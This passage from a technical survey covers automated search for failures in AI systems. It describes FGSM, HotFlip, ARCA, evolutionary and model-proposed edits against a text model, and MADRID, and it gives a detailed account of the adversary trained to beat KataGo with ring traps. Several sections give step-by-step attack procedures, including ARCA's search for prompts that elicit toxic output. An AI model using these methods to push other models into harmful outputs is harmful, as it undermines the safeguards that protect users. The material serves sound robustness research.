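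A human expert may know that a program misjudges a position without knowing how to reach that position against it. Players have sometimes managed both. Zahavy and colleagues recount how the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura beat Rybka, the top chess engine of 2008, by closing the position, offering sacrifices and letting the engine overreach. But such wins became rarer as engines improved. A human can try only a limited number of plans against a strong program, and most of them lose before the weakness matters.

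Experts are better at recognising what failures have in common than at estimating how much damage those failures could do. Ladders come up in ordinary games, so players knew they mattered, but a misjudged ring of stones could look like a curiosity. Experts may also miss failures that nobody has had a reason to look for. Spight raised this possibility about mirror Go, suggesting that programs with similar training could share a blind spot. People who learn from those programs, or practise mainly against them, may come to share it.

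## Search methods for inputs made of discrete parts

Automatic search can find failures that no expert has thought to look for, but the standard attack on image classifiers doesn't carry over to Go boards, numbers or text. That attack shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that most increases the classifier's error. For an image $x$ with the right label $y$ and a loss $J$ that is large when the classifier is wrong, the altered image is

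$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x,y)),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small step size. One backward pass through the network gives the gradient for all the pixels, and the altered picture still shows the same thing. In a test that *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) reports, a classifier got 89.4% of such images wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

### Why following the gradient breaks down

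A point on a Go board is empty, black or white, and a digit is 7 or 8. Neither can take a value in between. The gradient at 7 describes the effect of moving slightly towards 8, which would not produce a legal input, and it may poorly predict the effect of changing the 7 to an 8.

Even the smallest legal change to an input can also alter the right answer. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of changing "good" to "bad" in a film review, which should change a classifier's verdict. An image attack can reuse the original label as the correct answer because the picture has hardly changed. For addition, a short program can work out the new sum, so the model can still be checked when the answer changes. But for a Go position or a word problem, judging the altered input may take far more work than running the model on it.

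Tree search and sampling also block the gradient. If a Go program plays its most visited move, a tiny change in the network's output usually leaves the move unchanged, but occasionally switches it abruptly. A language model that always picks the most likely token behaves the same way. In *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023) avoid this problem by raising the probability of a chosen output, which changes smoothly. Once the whole output has a probability above 0.5, each of its tokens must be the most likely at its position, so the model will produce it.

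### Enumerating small cases and small changes

The simplest alternative is to list every legal input up to some size, run the model on each and check the answers. This needs only the model's outputs and finds every failure up to that size, but it is practical only for small inputs. Testing addition on every pair of numbers below 1,000 takes a million runs, while pairs of up to 20 digits would take $10^{40}$. Small inputs may also lack the structure that causes a failure. A very small Go board, for example, has little room for a ring of stones with enemy groups inside and outside it.

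A search can instead enumerate small changes to realistic inputs. In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (2022), Lan, Zhang and colleagues took positions from recorded Go games and added stones that should have made no difference. They added either one stone and a pass, or one stone of each colour, so that the same player was still to move. They used KataGo with 800 visits as an "examiner" to check whether the stones were harmless. The stones could change the estimated chance of winning by at most 10 percentage points, and they had to lie inside one side's territory, where people can easily see that they are pointless.

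An average game still produced about 600,000 altered positions, too many for the examiner to check. The team therefore worked backwards from the end of each game. A stone that matters late in the game usually matters earlier too, so once they found one, they didn't check it again at earlier positions.

They also used the target network to filter the candidates. Let $V$ be the examiner's estimate of the chance of winning, $v$ the target's estimate, $s$ the original position and $s'$ the altered one. If the target must be wrong by at least 0.5 on $s'$, and the examiner's estimates for the two positions may differ by at most 0.1, then

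$$|v(s') - V(s)| \ge 0.5 - 0.1 = 0.4.$$

The examiner has already calculated $V(s)$, so this check needs only one run of the target network. It removed more than 99% of the candidates and cannot discard a real counterexample, though the backward shortcut might. The whole search was usually over 100 times faster than brute force.

With two added stones, the team got KataGo's network, playing without search, to choose a move that was at least 50 percentage points worse in 92% of games. They also attacked KataGo while it used search on 19 of these games, which AlphaGo Zero had played against itself. They succeeded in all 19 when KataGo had 25 visits and in 13 when it had 50. Three amateur players then checked 100 examples from across the experiments and quickly agreed that the added stones were harmless in 90% of them. The players could see that the target's move was wrong in every case where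 the target played without search, but in only 70% of cases where it searched.

Wang and colleagues object that the move history is unrealistic and that an attacker who could dictate KataGo's moves could simply make it resign. Lan and colleagues' own finding that the programs relied too heavily on the last move supports the first objection. When they averaged the network's move probabilities over two orderings of the recent moves and repeated the attack, the attack's success rate fell from 84% to 58% with one stone and from 100% to 89% with two. The history therefore explains some of the failures, but probably not most of the two-stone ones. Lan and colleagues also had no systematic way to bring about such positions in a game.

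In NoGo, a related game with no human experts, the judge was a weak program that had lost all 1,000 of its games against the target network. The search still found mistakes by the target that the weak program could recognise in half of the 20 games examined.

### Sampling by structural feature

When the inputs suspected of causing failures are rare, a searcher can build them directly. The searcher chooses a feature, such as whether a group of stones forms a loop, generates equally many inputs for each value of the feature, and compares the failure rates. If the suspected inputs make up 1 in 100,000 ordinary inputs, collecting 100 of them at random takes about 10 million draws, while a suitable generator can produce them in 100. Testers of arithmetic networks often choose the length of a chain of carries as the feature.

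This method needs only the model's answers, and it gives a failure rate for every class. It can't reveal a class that depends on a feature nobody chose. Generated inputs may also look unusual in other ways, so the comparison class should come from the same generator.

### Random changes, hill-climbing and evolution

Fuzzing, a software testing technique, randomly changes inputs that already work and checks for failures. It needs only the model's outputs and an oracle, and it is good at finding odd formats that the model handles badly. But it does not use earlier results, so it is unlikely to find a failure that requires several coordinated changes.

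Hill-climbing starts from one input, tries random changes and keeps those that raise a score, such as the probability that the model assigns to a wrong answer. *TROPT* (2026), a framework that runs many text-search methods under the same limit on computation, includes a version that replaces a block of neighbouring tokens at random. This version tries 128 candidates per step, shortens the block over time and restarts after 50 steps without improvement.

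A searcher can save queries by first finding which words matter. *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (2025) compares two ways to do this. Removing each word in turn takes one query per word, or 500 for a 500-word text. Removing half the text at a time, then splitting whichever half mattered more, would take about 18. But this second method can miss words with subtle effects, because it discards half of the remaining text at each step. Splitting the text into more than two parts is a compromise between the two methods.

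Evolutionary search keeps a population of good inputs instead of a single one. Liu, Wang and Xiao (2026), in *FlipJev*, tried it on Jev, a commercial language model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers. They added a short text to documents that Jev had classified correctly, and banned words that named the subject of the question so that the right answer would stay the same. Their search works as follows:

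1. Keep the 16 best added texts found so far.
2. Make 64 new ones by inserting, deleting, replacing or moving words, using the better texts more often as starting points.
3. Query Jev with each new text and score it by the probability of the wrong answer.
4. When that probability passes 0.5, repeat the query to confirm the result, then shorten the text and confirm it again.

They changed Jev's answer for 58 of 180 documents, and a search of 2,000 queries took only about two minutes.

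Hill-climbing and evolution both depend on a score that improves before the failure occurs. In Go, the victim's estimate of its winning chances may be useless as that score. KataGo's estimate stayed above 99.5% in the games it lost by passing, so a search that tried to lower the estimate would have had little sign of progress.

### Keeping many kinds of failure

Evolutionary search can also fill its population with variants of the easiest failure. Quality-diversity search avoids this by keeping the best input of each kind. The usual algorithm, MAP-Elites, divides inputs into cells according to features the searcher chooses and fills some of the cells with random inputs. It then repeatedly picks a stored input, changes it at random and scores the result. The new input goes into the cell that matches its features if that cell is empty or holds a lower-scoring input, which it replaces.

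Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, used this algorithm in a method called MADRID. The victim was TiZero, a program trained for 45 days to play an 11-a-side football video game. Each input was a starting position for the players and the ball, and each cell was one of 160 areas of the pitch where the ball could be.

Nobody knows the best way to play from each position, so they compared TiZero with 51 reference players, made up of 48 versions saved during its training and three simple bots. The score was an estimate of regret,

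$$V(\text{reference}, \text{TiZero}) - V(\text{TiZero}, \text{TiZero}),$$

where $V$ is 1 if the first team scores, −1 if it concedes and 0 if neither happens, averaged over four short games. A high score means that another player did better from the same position, which rules out positions where nobody could have done better.

Random starting positions gave an average regret slightly below zero, because TiZero was usually the stronger player. Sampling at random but keeping the worst case for TiZero in each cell did almost as well as MADRID at first. MADRID later did better because it modified positions it had already stored. By the end, the reference player scored against TiZero in about 70% of cases. In the stored positions, TiZero sometimes passed to players who were clearly offside and sometimes shot at its own goal.

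A MADRID run of 5,000 iterations took about 8.5 days. The stored regrets are probably too high, because keeping the best of many four-game averages favours lucky results. MADRID keeps only one position per cell for each reference player, so a shooting error can displace an offside error that starts in the same part of the pitch. Football positions are continuous, so MADRID can change them by adding small random numbers, but a version for Go would have to add, move or remove stones and then check that the position was legal. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) applies the same approach to language models, including on question answering.

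### Using gradients to rank replacements

A searcher who has the model's weights can still use gradients to estimate which jumps are worth trying. HotFlip represents each character of a text as a list of numbers, with a 1 for the character that is present and a 0 for every other. Replacing character $a$ with $b$ at position $i$ then changes the loss by approximately

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(a)}}.$$

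One forward and one backward pass give this estimate for every possible replacement. Testing each replacement directly would take 13,800 runs for a 200-character text with a 70-character alphabet. To combine several changes, HotFlip uses a beam search, which extends the few most promising sequences of changes at each step.

Using HotFlip, Ebrahimi and colleagues fooled a news classifier on more than 90% of articles by changing single characters, which rarely affects the meaning, even when they required the classifier to be 90% confident in its wrong answer. They also attacked a classifier that judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, replacing whole words under rules meant to preserve the meaning, but this produced only 41 examples, or 2% of the sentences the classifier had got right. *White-to-Black* (2019) notes another drawback, that HotFlip learns nothing from one text that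 would help with the next.

Jones and colleagues' algorithm, ARCA, looks for a prompt that makes a language model produce a chosen output or kind of output. It changes one token at a time:

1. Choose a position in the prompt, or in the output if that isn't fixed.
2. Estimate the score of every possible token there, using the average of gradients calculated at several random tokens.
3. Calculate the exact score of the most promising tokens and keep the best one.
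4. Move to the next position, and stop when the model produces a suitable output or the budget runs out.

Jones and colleagues suspect that averaging helps because the gradient at one token is a poor guide to very different tokens. They tested ARCA on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, with toxic comments as the target outputs. For three-token outputs that at least one method could produce, ARCA succeeded in 58% of runs. AutoPrompt, which uses a single gradient, succeeded in 29%, and GBDA, which adjusts probabilities over all tokens, succeeded in 4%.

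Many of the prompts were gibberish, although a term that rewards likely text made them more natural. The gibberish matters if the claim under test covers only questions that a person might ask. ARCA also needs the model's weights, so searching a closed model depends on prompts transferring from another model. Given a sample of 100 prompts found on GPT-2, GPT-3 produced the same first token for half and a toxic output for a fifth.

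ARCA also exploited errors in the neural network used to detect toxic outputs, so the researchers switched to a simpler score based on individual tokens.

A searcher should also check that the gradient is helping. *TROPT* includes a version of one gradient method that uses random numbers in place of the gradient. If that version does equally well with the same amount of computation, access to the weights has not improved the search.

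### Letting a language model propose changes

A language model can write edits that keep a text readable, and it needs only the answers of the model under attack. A separate checker has to confirm that each edited question still has the expected answer. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used this approach on Jev in *JevAdvBench*. In each round, a language model received the question, its right answer and the results of earlier attempts, and proposed 24 edits. The program tried them all and kept the most damaging one.

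In a sample of 465 cases, a single proposal turned 13.1% of right answers into wrong ones, and the full search turned 43.2%. But the full search also made many more attempts, so the comparison doesn't show how much the feedback helped. A fairer test would give independent proposals the same budget. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) makes this comparison for language models that write and improve programs. Rerunning the candidate programs removed an apparent fivefold gain on one task and the ranking of methods that resulted from it.

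The checker kept 5,586 of the 7,802 edits to Jev's questions (72%). It kept 93% of the paraphrases but only 43% of the edits that added supposedly irrelevant background. So adding a sentence meant to be irrelevant often makes the expected answer doubtful. Reordering the answer options needed no check, because it cannot change which option is right.

The checkers were language models too. Since the first check was lenient, the team applied stricter rules to every edit that had fooled a model, and removed an edit only if a model from another provider agreed. This is cheaper than human review, but the models may miss the same errors. A language model may also propose mostly familiar kinds of changes, which would make this approach less suitable for finding strange inputs.

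### Adversaries in cooperative games

Researchers can also train a player to act as the adversary. This gives the adversary a sensible goal in Go, where whatever hurts the victim helps its opponent. In a cooperative game, though, an adversary rewarded for the victim's failure can earn its reward by refusing to cooperate. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) call this self-sabotage in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*.

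A small game based on one of their examples shows the problem. The victim chooses A or B while its partner chooses C, D or E. They share a payoff of 1 for A with C or B with D, 0 for A with D or B with C, and −1 whenever the partner chooses E. An unrestricted adversary playing the partner always chooses E, which reveals nothing about the victim because the payoff is −1 whether it chooses A or B.

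Lauffer and colleagues require the adversary's strategy to be the best reply to at least one strategy that a partner could have. Choosing D meets this rule because it is the best reply to B, and it exposes a victim that always chooses A. The rule excludes choosing E, which is never the best reply. In games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the rule changes nothing, so a Go adversary doesn't need it.

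The training method, rational policy gradient, enforces the rule by adding a player called a manipulator. The adversary trains only to do well with the manipulator. The manipulator learns to play so that the habits the adversary picks up from it work badly with the victim. To train the manipulator, the method calculates how its behaviour affects the adversary's next learning steps.

The team tried this in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The victim scored 240 when paired with a copy of itself but only 4.6 with the adversary. The victim had learned a routine in which both cooks move clockwise around each other, while the adversary had learned to go anticlockwise, which is just as sensible.

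In a coin-collecting game, this kind of adversary found weaknesses inconsistently. One victim scored 0.98 with a copy of itself and still scored 0.96 with the adversary. A variant that looked for partners with whom another player could do much better than the victim cut the victim's score to 0.16. The method also needs extra computation and large batches of games, and the team has no proof that it always produces a rational adversary.

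### Choosing a method and running the search

The choice depends on the domain, the searcher's access to the model and the cost of judging an answer.

| Domain | Access needed | Cost of the oracle | Suitable method | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short sums and small puzzles | Answers | Low | Enumerate every case | Failures that appear only at larger sizes |
| Long sums and generated puzzles | Answers | Low | Sample by structural feature, then mutate the failures | Features nobody chose |
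| Go positions | Network outputs | High, if it needs a deep search | Enumerate small changes and filter them cheaply | Positions unlike the recorded games |
| Complete Go games | Network outputs | Low, because the rules decide | Train an opponent by play | Weaknesses other than the first one it learns to exploit |
| Simulated team games | Ability to set up and run games | Medium, because results vary | Quality-diversity search | Different errors that fall in the same cell |
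| Cooperative games | Ability to play many games with the victim | Low | Rational policy gradient | Weaknesses that training reaches only sometimes |
| Text with a fixed target output | Weights | Low | Gradient-guided token replacement | Natural-sounding prompts |
| Text with a fixed set of answers | Probabilities | Low, if the edits preserve the answer | Evolutionary search | Failures that give no warning in the score |
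| Reasoning problems in words | Answers | High, if people must review the edits | Language-model proposals with a checker | Strange inputs |

A searcher should set a query limit before starting and apply the same limit to every method, including random sampling. Proposing and checking inputs should count toward the limit, as should running the victim model. The limit also helps in estimating how many failures could be due to chance. When Hu, Zhang and colleagues sent Jev the same questions again, 0.17% of its right answers became wrong. At that rate, 1,000 harmless edits would produce one or two apparent failures by chance, so the searcher should rerun every input that seems to cause a failure.

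Removing near-duplicates avoids counting one weakness hundreds of times. In Go, a program can group positions that differ only by rotation or reflection. It can also group positions that differ only by a swap of colours, provided that it swaps the player to move and adjusts the komi. For text, it can group failures that come from the same original question or the same edit. Reporting the counts both before and after grouping is useful because many variants of one failure may still help with diagnosis.

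Researchers should also log failed searches, including the method, starting inputs, random seed, number of queries and best score reached. Without these records, readers can't tell whether ten counterexamples came from ten searches or ten thousand. The best scores also help distinguish searches that nearly succeeded from those that never made progress. A lack of progress may only mean that the search used the wrong scoring function.

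## Training an opponent to beat a superhuman Go program

Wang and colleagues trained a second neural network solely to beat KataGo. They relied on this network both to find a weakness in KataGo and to steer games towards it.

### Victim-play

Wang's team replaced self-play with what they call victim-play. The adversary plays against a fixed copy of KataGo and learns only from positions where it was the adversary's turn. Training on KataGo's turns as well would teach the adversary to imitate the program it is supposed to exploit.

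Keeping the victim fixed also simplifies the problem, because an opponent that never changes is effectively part of the environment. The adversary then has a one-player task, which is to find the moves that win most often against this particular program. Training only approximates the best possible reply, so the adversary's results give a lower bound on KataGo's exploitability.

The team started the adversary's network from random parameters. Their gray-box access did not let them copy KataGo's weights, and they also expected a random start to encourage exploration, whereas a copy of KataGo might have just become a stronger Go player. The adversary's network had 6 blocks of layers, compared with 40 in the KataGo network they attacked, and took about a fiftieth as much computation to evaluate a position.

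### A search that expects the victim's mistakes

The adversary chooses its moves with a tree search much like KataGo's. An ordinary search uses one network for both players, so it models the opponent as evaluating positions the same way the searcher does. An adversary that searched this way would rarely set a trap, because its search would predict that the victim would avoid it.

Suppose that a move wins if the victim ignores it and loses if the victim defends. An ordinary search that has found the defence will value the move at close to −1. But if the victim's network would ignore the move nine times in ten, its real value against this victim is

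$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-1) = 0.8.$$

Adversarial Monte Carlo tree search (A-MCTS) arrives at the second figure by asking the victim's network what it would play. Each walk down the tree follows one rule for each player:

- On the adversary's turn, the search picks a move by the usual formula, using the adversary's own policy.
- On the victim's turn, the search runs the victim's network on the position $s$ and draws a move at random from its policy, $a \sim \pi_{\text{victim}}(\cdot \mid s)$.

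The averages and visit counts leave out unfinished positions where the victim is to move. This suits a network trained only on the adversary's turns.

This is the sampling version, A-MCTS-S. It predicts a victim without search almost perfectly but underestimates one that searches, because the search may find a defence that the victim's policy would have missed. A recursive version, A-MCTS-R, runs the victim's entire search at every victim turn in the tree. This is accurate but takes a lot of computation. An adversary with 600 visits facing a victim with 4,096 could need about 2.5 million evaluations of the victim's network to choose one move.

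Wang and colleagues therefore trained with the sampling version, and tested separately whether a form of recursion that needed less compute would help. They took five games in which the adversary had reached a winning position against KataGo with 1 million visits and then made a mistake that lost it. When the adversary simulated only 10 of the victim's visits, it avoided the mistake in two of the five positions. With 100 simulated visits it avoided three, and with 100,000 all five. Even a rough model of the victim's search can therefore help the adversary, though five positions are too few to estimate how much it would raise the win rate.

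### A curriculum of stronger victims

A network with random parameters loses almost every game to KataGo, so it learns little about which moves were better. KataGo's extra training targets help somewhat, because the network can still learn from a lost game who ends up owning each part of the board. The main remedy was a curriculum in which the adversary started against a weak victim and moved to a stronger one whenever it won often enough. This was possible because KataGo's developers publish networks from its entire training history.

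The curriculum had 28 stages. The adversary first trained against an early 6-block network, then nine later networks, and then the strongest one, all without search. The strongest network remained the victim for the rest of the curriculum, while its visits rose from 2 to 131,072, roughly doubling at most stages. The adversary advanced to the next stage when it won more than 50% of its games, or 75% once the victim used search. Every victim had the patch against early passing, so the adversary had to win some other way.

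A Go expert on the team sampled games from across the training run to see how the attack developed. Early on, the adversary beat the weakest victim without any strategy that the expert could identify. By about 220 million training steps, its play followed a recognisable strategy. It let KataGo build a huge group that was short of liberties, and scattered single stones and ko fights around it. KataGo would then fill one of the group's last two liberties to keep its stones connected, and the adversary would capture the whole group. Some of these groups were rings, but most weren't. The strategy beat KataGo's strongest network when that network played without search, but almost never worked when it searched with 4,096 visits.

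From about 270 million training steps, the adversary mostly attacked rings. Until nearly 500 million steps, it still struggled against victims that used search. Its traps then started to become inescapable several moves before the capture, when the capture was still too far ahead for KataGo's search to detect in time.

Meanwhile, the adversary's results against the weakest victim had got worse. The expert didn't think this early network judged the positions any better. It made many defensive moves when it was far ahead, as human beginners do, and some of them happened to save the group. Better players don't defend a group they consider safe, which in this case helped the adversary.

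### A similar method tried on AlphaZero

Timbers, Bard and colleagues (2022) developed much the same method at about the same time in *Approximate Exploitability*. Their method, called approximate best response, also trains a network against a fixed opponent and uses the opponent's policy to predict the opponent's moves during search. It works in games with hidden information too, such as poker, where the search first has to sample a plausible set of hidden cards.

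Nobody can compute the exact best response in Go, so the researchers checked the method on games small enough for a computer to do so. Against fairly sophisticated strategies in a simple card game and in small versions of the board game Scotland Yard, the trained opponent won between 94.9% and 99.9% as much as the exact best response would have.

In Go they attacked AlphaZero. An opponent trained directly against the standard version with 800 visits won roughly 20% of its games. A curriculum that raised AlphaZero's visits from 1 to 800 in seven steps brought the win rate to around 90%. Wang and colleagues read the training curves as showing a win rate of 90% against AlphaZero without search and 65% against AlphaZero with 800 visits. They estimate that AlphaZero with 800 visits plays between the level of the world's top 300 humans and slightly above the best human, but they could not test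 this directly because the program is proprietary.

Timbers and colleagues also compared two versions of AlphaZero that had learned their value estimates in different ways. One won about 77% of the games between them. Without a curriculum, the trained opponent beat this stronger version in about 40% of games and the weaker one in only about 20%. A developer who chose the winner of the head-to-head match might therefore have chosen the more exploitable program. The evidence is limited, because both figures are lower bounds on how often an opponent could win, and the curriculum results showed that such bounds can be far below the true rate. The weaker version may have been just as exploitable but harder to learn to beat.

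### Results against KataGo

The cyclic adversary, which Wang's team trained with the 28-stage curriculum, used 600 visits a move in all of these games.

| Victim | Visits a move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched KataGo | No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| Original KataGo | No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| Patched KataGo | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Original KataGo | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
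| Original KataGo | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| Original KataGo | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The adversary trained only against the patched program, so its wins against the original show that the attack doesn't depend on a flaw in the patch. The results in the last two rows are less certain than the others. Winning 36 games out of 50 is compatible with a true win rate between about 58% and 83%.

These win rates give a lower bound on exploitability. The half point in the komi rules out draws, so if a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, a win rate of $w$ gives an average score of $2w - 1$. Two perfect players who each take Black in half of their games would average zero, so KataGo's exploitability at 4,096 visits is at least $2 \times 0.973 - 1 \approx 0.95$, out of a maximum of 1.

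The adversary tends to win or lose by a lot. *Adversarial policies in Go* lists ten games against the patched program playing with 4,096 visits. The adversary won eight of them by 47.5 to 133.5 points and lost the other two by 155.5 and 231.5. The adversary gives up most of the board to set its trap, so it has almost nothing left if the trap fails.

Wang and colleagues estimate that training took the equivalent of about 2,200 days on one V100 graphics processor, or 14% of their estimate for KataGo's own training. The adversary played only about a million games, less than 2% as many as KataGo, but games towards the end of training took a lot of computation because the victim was searching so much. An earlier version that had used 7.6% of KataGo's training computation already won 94% of its games against the patched program with 4,096 visits. Much of the later training therefore improved the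 win rate only slightly at that setting.

### How much search helps the victim

More search protects KataGo to some extent. The Go expert took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits a move and found the last position in each where it could still have won. With 500,000 visits, KataGo chose a winning move in eight of these positions. The games were against an older adversary that had never trained against a victim using more than 256 visits.

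The fully trained adversary set deeper traps. The expert compared 25 of its wins against KataGo at 10 million visits with 25 wins against opponents that searched less. The decisive mistake came an average of 8.4 moves before the capture in the first set and 6.4 in the second. The team also took five games that KataGo had lost at 1 million visits, went back to the last position in each where it could still win, and gave it 1 billion visits to choose a move. It chose a losing move in all five.

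Even 10 million visits would take KataGo over an hour per move on good consumer hardware, so letting it search for longer was not a practical fix. The adversary gained nothing from searching beyond 600 visits. It beat an opponent that examined nearly 17,000 times as many positions, so it can't have been winning by reading further ahead.

### One game in detail

In a game the expert analysed closely, the adversary played White against the patched program with 1,600 visits. White's first moves were poor, and before move 10 KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90%. A strong human would have judged Black's position just as favourably.

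At move 20, White began building a small group in one quarter of the board. By normal standards this group was dead, because it enclosed only a two-by-two square, which is too small for two eyes. Elsewhere White stayed close to the edges and let Black control the centre. The expert suspects that this helps the adversary later, because KataGo is so strong in the centre that it may ignore moves there.

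At move 74, White started to use its dead stones. KataGo, playing Black, had to go around them, and over about the next hundred moves its stones formed a closed loop. White slowly surrounded this loop from the outside. KataGo could have saved it with any of several simple moves that the expert thought someone with only a few months' experience of Go might find. Its last chance came at move 189, but it played elsewhere, and after that the loop could not escape. The game went on for another 109 moves, but KataGo was too far behind to recover.

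KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of such a game, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. In one game, the estimate swung wildly during a ko fight between moves 248 and 272 before settling on a loss. The adversary's estimates changed much more slowly and were less confident. Since the adversary's network is far smaller than KataGo's, a lack of capacity is unlikely to explain why KataGo predicts these games so much worse.

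The expert also examined ten games that the adversary lost. In each, the adversary had set up a complete ring or one missing a single stone. In four of them, it could have captured the ring immediately or on its next turn but did not. Sometimes this happened because its sampling search predicted that KataGo would not defend, so capturing immediately had no advantage over capturing later. In the other six, KataGo broke out by capturing some of the surrounding stones or connecting to another group. The expert couldn't tell whether KataGo had detected the danger, because a player who is far ahead might naturally make the same moves to tidy up the position.

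### A weak player by any other measure

The team put the adversary on KGS, an online Go server, where anyone could play it for a month. After more than 2,300 games it ranked at around 17 kyu. Kyu ranks run from about 30 for a complete beginner down to 1, with dan ranks above that for stronger amateurs, so 17 kyu is a novice's level. The ranking is useful because the team's own comparison with a human was small. According to *Human games*, a page on the project's website, the novice who beat the cyclic adversary was Tony Wang, the paper's first author, and he played it only twice. He won by 65.5 points as White and 36.5 as Black.

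### Other programs and human players

Wang and colleagues then tested the adversary, without further training, on two other superhuman programs. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero with up to 40,000 visits a move, and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo with 80,000. Even top professionals almost never beat these programs, so any wins by a novice-strength player are striking.

The adversary was still using KataGo's network to predict the moves of Leela Zero and ELF, so its predictions kept failing. Setting up a ring takes more than a hundred moves, and a program with the same blind spot can spoil the plan by accident if it prefers a different move along the way. The low percentages are therefore not evidence that Leela Zero and ELF judge rings better than KataGo does. To test whether they shared the weakness, someone had to attack them with a more flexible version of the plan.

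Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, did this himself. He studied the adversary's game records and then played without a computer's help. His plan had three parts:

1. Place a small group where the program will surround it, so that the surrounding stones form a ring.
2. Surround the ring from the outside.
3. Make the capture certain before the program defends, while keeping enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

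In a game against KataGo with 100,000 visits, he had the inner group in place by move 36. By move 95 he had arranged the position so that KataGo's best move was the one that closed the ring. He had surrounded the ring by move 122, and KataGo resigned at move 210. If KataGo avoided rings altogether as a defence, it would sometimes have to play a worse move, as at move 95.

He also beat Leela Zero with 100,000 visits. In a longer series against Leela Zero with 4,096 visits, he won six of nine games, according to *Human games*. On KGS he won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, the strongest program available there at the time. JBXKata005 was a customised version of KataGo run by someone outside the team. He also captured the ring in the game he lost, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win.

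Pelrine then gave JBXKata005 a head start of three stones, then five, then nine, and won each time. With nine extra stones, a top professional would be almost certain to beat any opponent, human or machine. Pelrine's encirclement in the nine-stone game had many gaps, and the program could easily have made its group live or captured important stones, but it did neither.

Other players have since used the attack against KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and two other strong programs, FineArt and Sai. These results are better evidence of a shared weakness than the adversary's win rates of 6.1% and 3.5%. They also show that the attack is a general strategy that people can understand and adapt, rather than an exact sequence of moves that happens to confuse one network.

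### What it takes to beat KataGo by playing well

Shin Jin-seo's two-stone match in July 2026 shows how hard KataGo is to beat by ordinary means. In all three games, Shin played Black and had five hours, then 30 seconds a move. KataGo had to move within 20 seconds and, 羊城晚报 reports, had to stop calculating while Shin was thinking.

According to an automatically generated DoNews brief, *申真谞受让两子不敌KataGo，首局245手投子*, Shin resigned the first game on 17 July after 245 moves. He won the second on 19 July by 4.5 points after nearly five hours. This made him the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game, even with two stones, according to 천 (2026), *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*. He won the deciding game on 21 July by 11.5 points (观察者网, 2026, *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI*).

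Shin's two winning margins were both smaller than his head start. If two stones are worth about 17 points, KataGo made up roughly 12 points in the second game and 5 or 6 in the third. So KataGo narrowed the lead of the world's best player even in the games he won, although he had far more time to think. Pelrine, who is much weaker than Shin, gave a version of KataGo nine stones and still won. The two men faced different versions of the program, years apart, so their results don't measure how much the attack is worth in stones. But the difference is far too large for general playing strength to explain Pelrine's wins.

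Shin's approach was almost the opposite of Pelrine's. In the second game he chose the Flying Dagger, the complicated opening that KataGo's developers had added to its training. He wanted to settle much of the board early so that KataGo would have less room to catch up. The third game was mostly a contest over territory, without a major fight in the middle of the board.

羊城晚报 explains that strong players avoid fighting programs like KataGo because, when the program leaves an unsettled group alone, they assume it has already found a way to save the group. This assumption is nearly always sensible against KataGo, but it may have helped to hide the weakness, because players who make it have no reason to attack a ring that KataGo leaves undefended.

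## Testing whether the Go failure comes from a missing concept

Pelrine's wins confirmed that several Go programs misjudge rings of stones, but a lost game doesn't show how the mistake arises in the network. Wu suspects the networks count a ring's liberties or eyes more than once, and he has proposed a mechanism specific enough to test.

### Counting by passing messages

The KataGo network that lost to the cyclic adversary was convolutional, so most of its layers pass information only between neighbouring points. In a LessWrong discussion, Wu compared this to a game of telephone, because information from distant points must pass through many layers, and each layer has to learn its own part of the process.

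Such a network could easily learn to pass liberty counts along connected stones. A stone that receives a count of three from its eastern neighbour and has one liberty of its own would pass a count of four to the west. If $l_i$ is the number of liberties beside stone $i$, the message from stone $i$ to its neighbour $j$ is

$$m_{i \to j} = l_i + \sum_{k \neq j} m_{k \to i},$$

where the sum covers the other stones of the group that touch stone $i$. Adding a stone's own liberties to all the messages it receives gives the total for the group. In a group shaped like a tree, with branches and ends but no loops, each liberty reaches each stone by exactly one route. The total is then right, provided that no empty point touches two of the group's stones.

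For example, consider a ring of 12 stones around the edge of a four-by-four square, with three liberties that each touch a different stone. Suppose the count starts from zero and travels only clockwise. At each step, every stone adds its own liberties to the number the stone behind it had one step earlier. The table compares this ring with a straight line of 12 stones that also has three liberties.

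| Steps | Count at every stone of the ring | Count at the last stone of the line |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 3 |
| 24 | 6 | 3 |
| 36 | 9 | 3 |

The line's count stops growing because its first stone receives nothing, while the ring's count rises by three on every lap. The ring would lose a capturing race against a group with five liberties, but a network that counted nine liberties for the ring would predict that it wins.

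To count correctly, the messages would need labels that show where each liberty came from or which part of the loop the count has already covered. Wu expects this to be harder to learn and to use more of the network's capacity. If he is right, the missing concept is this record of what the network has already counted. Small loops, such as the stones around a one-point eye, shouldn't cause trouble, because a few layers can cover the whole shape and such loops are extremely common in training.

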